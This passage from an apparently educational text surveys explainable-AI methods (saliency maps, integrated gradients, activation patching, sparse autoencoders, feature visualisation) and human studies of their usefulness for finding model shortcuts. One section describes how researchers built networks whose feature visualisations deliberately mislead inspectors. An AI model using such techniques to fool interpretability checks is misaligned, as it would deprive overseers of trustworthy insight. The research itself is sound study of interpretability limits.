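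The practical evidence is mixed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that logits helped gradient methods and integrated gradients find the right region, while methods related to Grad-CAM tended to do better with probabilities. When comparing two classes, using the difference between their logits avoids both problems, because g cancels and the derivative does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. It also fits the question an engineer is likely to ask, such as why the network chose "crack" over "stain".

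### Changing the units

Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier papers, by Kindermans and colleagues and by Ghorbani and colleagues, that showed how to manipulate explanations. Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and changed the network's first layer to cancel it. The new network produces the same outputs as the old one, so it seems reasonable to expect the same attributions.

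Engineers make this kind of shift when they change units. Suppose a network predicts how far a cable sags, relative to its position at 0 °C, and the sag increases by 0.5 mm per degree. One version of the network takes the temperature in degrees Celsius and the other in kelvins:

| | Celsius | Kelvin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | 0.5T | 0.5(T − 273.15) |
| Input on a 20 °C day | 20 | 293.15 |
| Predicted sag | 10 mm | 10 mm |
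| Gradient | 0.5 mm per degree | 0.5 mm per degree |
| Gradient times input | 10 mm | 146.6 mm |

The gradient passes the test, but gradient times input fails. Integrated gradients give the same two numbers as gradient times input if the baseline is zero in each set of units. If the baseline is the same physical temperature in both, such as 0 °C, which is 273.15 K, they give 10 mm both times. The failure comes from the choice of baseline, so an engineer can avoid it by choosing a physical condition instead of the number zero.

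Guided backpropagation also passes this test, because the shift changes no signal after the first layer's adjustment. A method can therefore be unaffected by a change of units and still show very little about what the network has learned.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani and colleagues made tiny changes to images that altered the explanation but not the predicted class. This is possible because, as with the surrogates described earlier, a small ripple in the output can change its slope a lot. Take a network that computes

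f(x) = x + 0.02 sin(100x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.02 sin(100x) has slope 1 + 2 cos(100x). At x = 0 the output is 0 and the slope is 3. At x = 0.031 the output is about 0.032 and the slope is about −1. Someone looking at the gradient would conclude that raising x raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second, although the two inputs are almost the same.

If the curvature is never larger than K, moving the input by a distance d changes the slope by at most Kd. Here K is 200, so a move of 0.01 could change the slope by as much as 2. Reducing the curvature makes the explanation more stable.

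There are two ways to do this, with different consequences. SmoothGrad leaves the network unchanged and, with enough noise, averages out the ripple, giving a slope close to 1 at both points. That slope summarises the overall trend well, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know how a very small change will affect the network's output.

An engineer can instead smooth the network itself, for example by replacing ReLU's sharp corner with a curve. The smoothed network's gradient is stable and accurate for that network, but pictures drawn from it describe the network in service only if the engineer also uses the smoothed network for predictions.

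*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee) describes other work in which some researchers find that attributions are sensitive to small changes in the input or the model, and others propose more robust methods. But greater stability is not always better. If a chain's two links can hold 2.00 and 2.01 kN, the gradient of its strength is (1, 0), because only the weaker link limits it. Strengthening that link by 0.02 kN changes the gradient to (0, 1). The explanation should change completely here, because the engineer now needs to strengthen the other link.

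An engineer can test whether instability matters for a crack detector by taking several photographs of the same crack within a few seconds. If the predictions agree but the maps highlight different places, the engineer shouldn't base a repair on any single map.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Better design cannot remove every limitation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. SHAP is a popular method that averages each input's effect over different orders of adding the inputs.

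The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline (or its average output over the baselines, if there are many). Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get.

The theorem also assumes that the possible models can behave one way near the input and another way further off, as neural networks can. It requires that the baseline lie outside the small region the user is asking about, and that the user see only the attributions.

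One input is enough to show why the theorem holds. Return to the warning score for a bearing, where x is its temperature above normal in tens of degrees, and the baseline is x = 0. The bearing is at x = 2, and the engineer wants to know whether a little more heat would raise the score. Here are three possible networks:

| Score | Attribution for temperature | Slope at x = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
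| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 |

All three scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But more heat would leave the first score unchanged, raise the second and lower the third.

Suppose the engineer uses a rule to turn the attribution into an answer. The attribution is 1 in all three cases, so the rule must give the answer "more heat raises the score" with the same probability, q, each time. It is right about the second network with probability q and about the third with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the engineer tossed a coin instead. For example, a rule that always gives this answer for a positive attribution is always right about the second network and always wrong about the third.

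The same construction works with more inputs. The model is a sum of one function per input, and each function can have any slope near the point of interest. Further from that point, one can bend each function until its total change from the baseline equals the desired attribution. Linearity and completeness determine the attributions, which are the same whatever the slopes.

This result concerns the worst case, so integrated gradients may still be informative for a typical trained network, whose functions may be much less awkward than the third one in the table. Extra knowledge can also help. If the engineer knows that the score is a straight line, an attribution of 1 over a distance of 2 means that the slope is 0.5. If they know that the score never falls as the temperature rises, they can rule out the third network, but they still can't tell the first from the second.

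The theorem applies only to complete methods. The plain gradient is not complete, and it gives the right answer to this question for all three networks. SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation aren't complete either, but the fact that the theorem doesn't apply to them is not evidence that they work.

It also does not affect questions about the baseline itself, such as how much higher the bearing's score is than a normal bearing's. The problem arises when someone uses the attribution to predict what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to other uses of attributions, including finding features a model should not rely on and advising people how to change a model's decision about them.

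They recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly to carry it out. For the bearing, the engineer can give the network temperatures 19, 20 and 21 °C above normal and compare the three scores. A photograph has thousands of pixels, which can change in too many combinations to try them all, so the engineer has to decide which changes matter, such as covering a stain or darkening the photograph.

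## Do gradient pictures help people find a model's faults?

Saliency maps have helped researchers find real faults in image classifiers. The best-known cases involve *shortcuts*, features that predict the answer in the training data but not in use, such as snow behind huskies. In these cases, the researchers also edited images to confirm that the classifier relied on the shortcut. Saliency maps have helped less in controlled experiments, especially when people don't know which fault to look for.

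### A tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on the same public collection of photographs, and both recognised horses very accurately. The team drew maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. These maps aren't plain gradients, but people read them the same way.

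For some horse photographs, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Few people look through all 9,963 images in the collection, so no one had noticed the pattern.

The team then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in "horse" much lower, but hardly affected the deep network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the map because they show that the tag changes the answer.

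Researchers call this a *Clever Hans* strategy, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

The deep network also had a shortcut: padding around the images helped it recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so a program padded the others, and the padding for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it later with a program that groups similar maps, and confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. An engineer with thousands of maps could use such a program to decide which ones to look at.

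### Markers on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way. Their negative X-rays came from one American hospital, and most of their positive ones came from figures in scientific publications. The networks did very well on new X-rays from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original networks when the team counted only Spanish X-rays with visible signs of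 COVID-19 as positive.

This test revealed a problem but not its cause, so the team drew maps with *expected gradients*, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or the edges of the image.

To check these suspicions, DeGrave and colleagues trained a *generative adversarial network*, which produces realistic images, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but it also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers' predictions usually changed for these altered X-rays.

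The team also swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive X-ray as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative one as much. These results leave little doubt that a marker can decide the model's answer, but one pair of X-rays doesn't show how often this happens.

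A test at another hospital might not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex at both groups of hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the test at the other hospital.

Some shortcuts, such as image sharpness and contrast, are also hard to show on a saliency map because they affect the whole image rather than one place in it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut in a dataset. Tests with these networks showed that sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public collection.

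### Planting faults on purpose

Famous discoveries don't show how often maps miss a fault. To find out, researchers can plant faults and see whether the maps reveal them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. When shown only the backgrounds, it still told sky from bamboo 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the shortcut of relying on the background. They used the SSIM similarity measure described earlier to compare maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. Random noise scored almost zero. Most methods therefore revealed this large, visible shortcut.

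Maps were much worse at revealing wrong labels. The team flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared each image's map with one from a network trained on the correct label. The two maps' similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so someone looking at a map would have little chance of spotting a wrong label.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated whether they would recommend each network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

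| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers noticed that the maps for the shortcut network did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected the network with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to catch shortcuts by eye, because a network with a shortcut can make correct predictions until it goes into use.

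### Known and unknown shortcuts

In the bird and dog experiment, the shortcut was visible in every picture. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when an engineer doesn't know about a shortcut and may have no images that contain it.

The researchers added shortcuts to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and was linked to one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty. The researchers called a network faulty if adding the shortcut to other images changed its answer to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

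If the engineer suspects the tag, they can draw maps for images that contain it. The faulty networks' maps did highlight the tag, but so did the sound networks' maps. The table gives the similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

| Images | Method | Faulty network | Sound network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
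| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog photographs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog photographs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps were closer to the ideal map than the faulty network's. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in a gradient map could not conclude that the network relied on it. A better test would be to remove the tag and see whether the network's answer changes.

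An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at images without it. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't there, so any warning would have to come from something odd elsewhere in the picture. On hand X-rays without tags, the faulty and sound networks' maps had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.37 for the gradient. The gradient maps differed quite a lot, but this would be little help in practice, because the engineer would rarely have a sound network for comparison. Blur was even harder to detect, and every method did poorly on it even when the shortcut was known.

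Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate networks on the same five-point scale, telling only some of them about possible shortcuts. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, while others saw results from *TCAV*, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as a tag. The median ratings were:

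| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, so the maps helped somewhat. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and warning people about the shortcut did not lower the rating further. Only people who had both TCAV and the warning rejected the faulty network.

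*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. A good score would show that an explanation contains useful information, but people might still miss it.

### Learning to predict a network

Another way to test whether maps help people understand a network is to ask people to predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues did this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). They recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, kept about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants saw images with the network's answers, and most also saw maps. They then predicted the network's answers for new images without maps. Some participants saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image regardless of the network, to check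 whether any map would help simply by making people pay more attention.

In one task, the network used the background to distinguish wolves from huskies. Another involved two plant families whose leaves are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and the third involved two species of fox that the network often confused. By the last of three rounds, participants predicted the network's answers correctly this often:

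| Map | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM helped most with the wolves and huskies, where a coarse map is enough to show that the network is using the background. Over all three rounds, SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit for the wolves and the leaves, but no method did for the foxes.

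Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail on the foxes because they show where the network's evidence is in the image but not what that evidence is. If the map highlights the ears of both species, the user still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. Maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. The same problem could arise with a crack detector that confuses cracks with scratches, because a map could highlight the same thin line in either case.

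They also found that a common automatic measure of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help people. It measures how far the network's score falls when a program removes the map's highest-ranked pixels. A map can pass this test and still be too complicated or vague to use.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

Engineers often want to know whether to believe a single prediction, which is different from learning how the network behaves. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined this and related questions in 19 small studies with 950 people in total. Participants who saw a bird photograph, a prediction and a Grad-CAM map believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

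In a harder task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own map, and had to choose the right one. The species names were hidden so that participants had to rely on the maps. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's own answer was right. When it was wrong, which is when people most need the maps, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

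Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, even incorrect ones. The high rates of belief are consistent with this, but the researchers compared participants' results with chance, not with those of people who saw no maps. The study is better evidence that maps do not help people tell right predictions from wrong ones than that maps cause misplaced trust.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include participants who saw no heatmap. They asked 320 members of the public to accept or reject a classifier's labels, given the image and the classifier's confidence. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap came from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object in a photograph without using the classifier.

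On ordinary photographs of many kinds of object, an automatic rule that accepted or rejected labels by confidence score alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the score were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. On photographs of dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule, probably because most of them knew little about dogs.

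The team also used a deliberately difficult mixture, in which two thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of those errors came from slight alterations designed to fool the classifier. Participants' accuracy was:

| Information besides the image and label | Many kinds of object | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and noticeable-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
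| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference and did about as well as a map that contained no information about the classifier. This suggests some of the benefit of heatmaps on ordinary photographs may come from drawing people's attention to the object. Showing people similar images helped with everyday objects but hurt with dogs, where those images often looked almost identical to the photograph even when the label was wrong. Rejecting every label would have been right about 67% of the time, better than any of the dog results.

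Nguyen and colleagues repeated the object task with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used similar images. The groups are too small to be conclusive, but the results don't suggest that experience makes Grad-CAM more useful.

### Comparing maps with radiologists

In medicine, researchers can check whether a map highlights the same places an expert would. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes a comparison of seven methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

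It is tempting to conclude that the maps were wrong, but the network may have been using different evidence from the radiologists. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that agreement is ambiguous too, because a map can highlight the expected object when the network is using something else. Suppose a radiologist marks a lesion on an X-ray that also has a hospital tag:

| The network uses | A faithful map highlights | An unfaithful map might highlight |
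| --- | --- | --- |
| The lesion | The lesion | The tag |
| The tag | The tag | The lesion |

If the map highlights the tag, either the network or the map could be at fault. If it highlights the lesion, both could be right or both could be wrong. Covering the tag and rerunning the network would help distinguish these cases. The radiologist's marks may also be incomplete, since a network could be using a real sign of disease that radiologists don't normally look for.

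Even a faithful map that agrees with experts doesn't rule out other faults. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found evidence of dataset bias even though their maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important.

### Inspecting circuit boards

The most encouraging result for engineers comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 factory workers to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Every worker saw a photograph of a good board and a quality score from an AI system. A randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps marking possible defects.

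| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI system alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of defects caught and the share of good boards approved. These figures imply that a typical worker with heatmaps missed about two defects instead of five and wrongly rejected about one good board instead of eight. Workers with heatmaps took no longer, at about five seconds per board.

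However, most of the improvement only brought workers up to the level of the AI system. On its own, the system caught almost exactly as many defects as the average worker with heatmaps, and its balanced accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower.

The heatmaps marked places where a board seemed to differ from a good one. They helped workers find defects in boards, but this doesn't show that they help people find shortcuts in the AI system. The test also contained more defects than workers would normally see.

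Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, mainly because radiologists who saw them accepted more of the AI system's correct predictions. However, these radiologists overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, while those without heatmaps overruled 57.7%. The results for factory workers and radiologists may differ because a factory worker can compare the highlighted spot with a photograph of a good board and see that a component is missing, whereas a radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without a lesion.

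## Does analysing a network's internal parts explain more?

Saliency maps relate a network's output to its input and leave out the calculations in between. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what those calculations do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as dividing a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The usual test is to change a part and see whether the output changes as predicted, which can show that an explanation is wrong.

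### Activation patching

The values that a network calculates on the way to its output are called *activations*. Suppose a crack detector has two of them, a and c, and an engineer suspects that a responds to thin dark lines and c to rust. The detector then calculates

score = max(0, 2a + c − 4)

The engineer has two photographs of a concrete wall, taken before and after a rusting steel bar cracked it:

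| Photograph | a | c | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After | 3 | 2 | 4 |

*Activation patching* tests which activation is responsible for the difference in the score:

1. Run the network on the "after" photograph and save its activations.
2. Run it on the "before" photograph, but replace a with the saved value of 3.
3. Let the rest of the network recalculate. The score becomes 6 + 1 − 4 = 3.
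4. Do the same for c. The score is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

Changing a alone restores most of the score, while changing c alone has no effect. If the engineer instead copies values from "before" to "after", replacing a lowers the score from 4 to 0, and replacing c lowers it from 4 to 3. So the detector does use c, but only when a is high enough.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the first direction finds activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second finds activations that are necessary to maintain it. The second direction can miss parts that matter. If either of two parts is enough to trigger a warning, replacing only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Language models contain backups like this. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which researchers disabled one part and other parts made up for about 70%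 of its effect.

A patch, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, can reveal only what differs between the two inputs. For example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *PatchLens* (2026) describes copying one activation into this run from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the landmark's identity. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model represents the language. Neither experiment would find a part that makes the model answer with a place name, because all three sentences need one.

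The crack experiment also doesn't show that a responds specifically to cracks, since it might respond to any dark line. To find out, the engineer could photograph the uncracked wall with the shadow of a cable across it. If a rises to 3, the detector will probably mistake shadows for cracks.

### Estimating the effect of a patch

Patching every part of a large network takes too long. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP\** that a language model with 70 billion weights has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Patching each one for a single pair of texts would take a month at a thousand runs a second.

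*Attribution patching* uses a gradient to estimate all the effects at once:

change in score ≈ (new value − old value) × ∂score/∂a

This is gradient times input, moved inside the network and with the other run's activation as the baseline. It needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass. For the crack detector, it gives:

| Photograph | Replacement | True change in score | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
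| After | a from 3 to 1 | −4 | −4 |
| After | c from 2 to 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Before | a from 1 to 3 | +3 | 0 |
| Before | c from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is perfect for the "after" photograph but misses the most important activation for the "before" photograph. There, 2a + c − 4 is −1, so the gradient is zero, as it was for the bearing's saturated warning score.

Kramár and colleagues found that saturation hides important parts of real language models too. They also describe how the gradient can miss a part whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a part raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 2. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by a quarter, the estimated total is zero. Their improved method recalculates the step that most often saturates instead of approximating it. It also repeats the estimate, each time blocking the gradient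 through a different layer, so that the two effects can't always cancel.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patches in 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. They trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, and correct for it by adding a curvature term:

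change in score ≈ gradient × d + ½ × curvature × d²

where d is the change in the activation. If the score were a², moving a from 1 to 3 would raise it by 8. The gradient alone predicts 2 × 2 = 4, and the curvature term adds the missing 4. Large changes work better in several small steps, with a new gradient and curvature at each. The table gives errors for two kinds of task: working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and completing a fact.

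| Model and task | Gradient only | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works very well for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and a single step can make things worse. A single step would also not help with the "before" photograph, because a flat line has no curvature. With five steps, the estimated effect of a would be 2.4 instead of 3.

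Exact patches on a few parts can help correct the estimates for the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), the errors on a single text tended to have the same sign, so the median error of the measured parts can be used to correct the other estimates. For example, if the errors for three measured parts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, then 0.3 is added to every other estimate. On one model, this correction gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than spending the same time on exact patches for the parts with the largest estimates.

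Engineers with small networks can avoid the problem by patching every unit. For a surrogate with 500 hidden units, this requires 500 extra runs per pair of designs, which may take less than a second. For large networks, Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the parts by gradient and then patching the top ones exactly, which removes false alarms. They also patch random groups of the remaining parts to look for important ones that the gradient missed.

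### Sparse autoencoders

Patching shows that an activation matters but not what it represents, and single neurons can be hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features.

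A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + e

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Training determines W, b, D and e. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second pushes most of the z's to zero. Ideally, only a few features are active for any input, and each corresponds to something a person can name. Researchers usually choose a name by looking at the inputs that activate a feature most. The name is a hypothesis, which they can test by changing the feature and observing the output.

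The reconstruction is never perfect, and a small error can greatly change what the next layer computes. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 0.2, and the autoencoder replaces the 0.2 with 0. The reconstruction (3, 0) keeps over 99% of the squared size of the activations. But if the next layer adds the first activation to 20 times the second, the result falls from 7 to 3.

Something similar happens in large models. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation that uses only the autoencoder's features therefore describes a noticeably worse model than the one people use. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here, most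 strongly to rare behaviour, because it contributes little to the average error.

### Feature visualisation

Another way to guess what a neuron does is to generate an image that strongly activates it. *Feature visualisation* starts with an image of random noise, calculates the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the image, and changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation. After many repetitions, the image may contain something recognisable, such as feathers.

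Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which these pictures are completely misleading. They took a neuron F that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier, E, which gives 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the artificial images that appear during visualisation. With a large constant k, the new neuron calculates

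A = max(0, F − k(1 − E)) + max(0, D − kE)

For a photograph, E = 1, so the second term is zero and A equals F, while for an artificial image the first term is zero and A equals D. The neuron therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its picture shows a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every neuron in the last layer of an image classifier, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made the pictures for all 512 units in one layer of another network almost identical without reducing its accuracy.

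These networks show that a company could fool an inspector who relied on the pictures, though ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit. So Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered classifier, Inception-V1. If a picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for the picture were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for unrelated photographs were. The similarity rose in the last third.

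A picture of the strongest input also reveals little about weaker ones. Take two neurons whose activations depend on a single input x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

If two neurons both have their lowest activation at x = 0 and their highest at x = 1, their feature visualisations are the same. Yet at x = 0.5, the first could have an activation of 0.001 and the second 0.999. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing a neuron's highest and lowest points is not enough to predict its other activations, even if we also know that the activation never falls as the inputs rise. They recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming an explanation.

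### Replacing parts of a network with formulas

For models of physical systems, researchers can sometimes turn the parts of a network into equations. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated particles that attract, repel or pull on each other like springs, and trained networks to predict each particle's acceleration. They used *graph networks*, in which one function calculates a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second function calculates the particle's acceleration from the total. Physicists also calculate a particle's acceleration by adding up the forces on it, so the messages might represent forces.

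Whether they did depended on the training. With 100 numbers in each message and no other restriction, the network had many ways to encode a force, just as the spring network could split a stiffness of 1.5 between two weights. Cranmer and colleagues tried penalising large messages, which pushes unneeded numbers towards zero, and separately tried limiting each message to two numbers for particles moving in a plane. They measured how well a combination of the true force components matched the messages, with 1 for a perfect match:

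| Force | No restriction | Penalty | Two numbers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity (1/r²) | 0.004 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.947 |

They then used *symbolic regression*, in which a program tries out many formulas and looks for a short one that fits well. Searching for a formula for the whole network would be hopeless. If each of its two functions has a billion candidate formulas, there are 10¹⁸ combinations, but searching for each function separately takes only two billion attempts. For the springs, the program found

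message ≈ 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r

where Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles in each direction and r is the total distance. (There was also a negligible constant.) The message is close to zero at r = 1, the length at which the simulated springs neither push nor pull. The program did not find the right formula in every case, especially when the messages had not become compact.

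The simulated forces were known in advance, so Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer. They predicted how much denser than average the matter was around each of 215,854 clumps of dark matter in a simulation of the universe. The formula from the network had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

The team repeated the exercise without the densest 20% of clumps, and tested the results on those clumps:

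| Model | Error on training data | Error on the densest clumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula from the network | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training data less well than the network did but was much more accurate on the new clumps. This is one problem in one simulation, so it doesn't show that formulas generally outperform networks outside the training data. But it does show a good way to use a network that nobody fully understands. Once the formula has passed its own test, people can use it instead of the network, even if it doesn't describe the network perfectly.

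A formula can still contain a shortcut. From the network trained on beams of fixed proportions, symbolic regression would probably recover

deflection = constant × F / E

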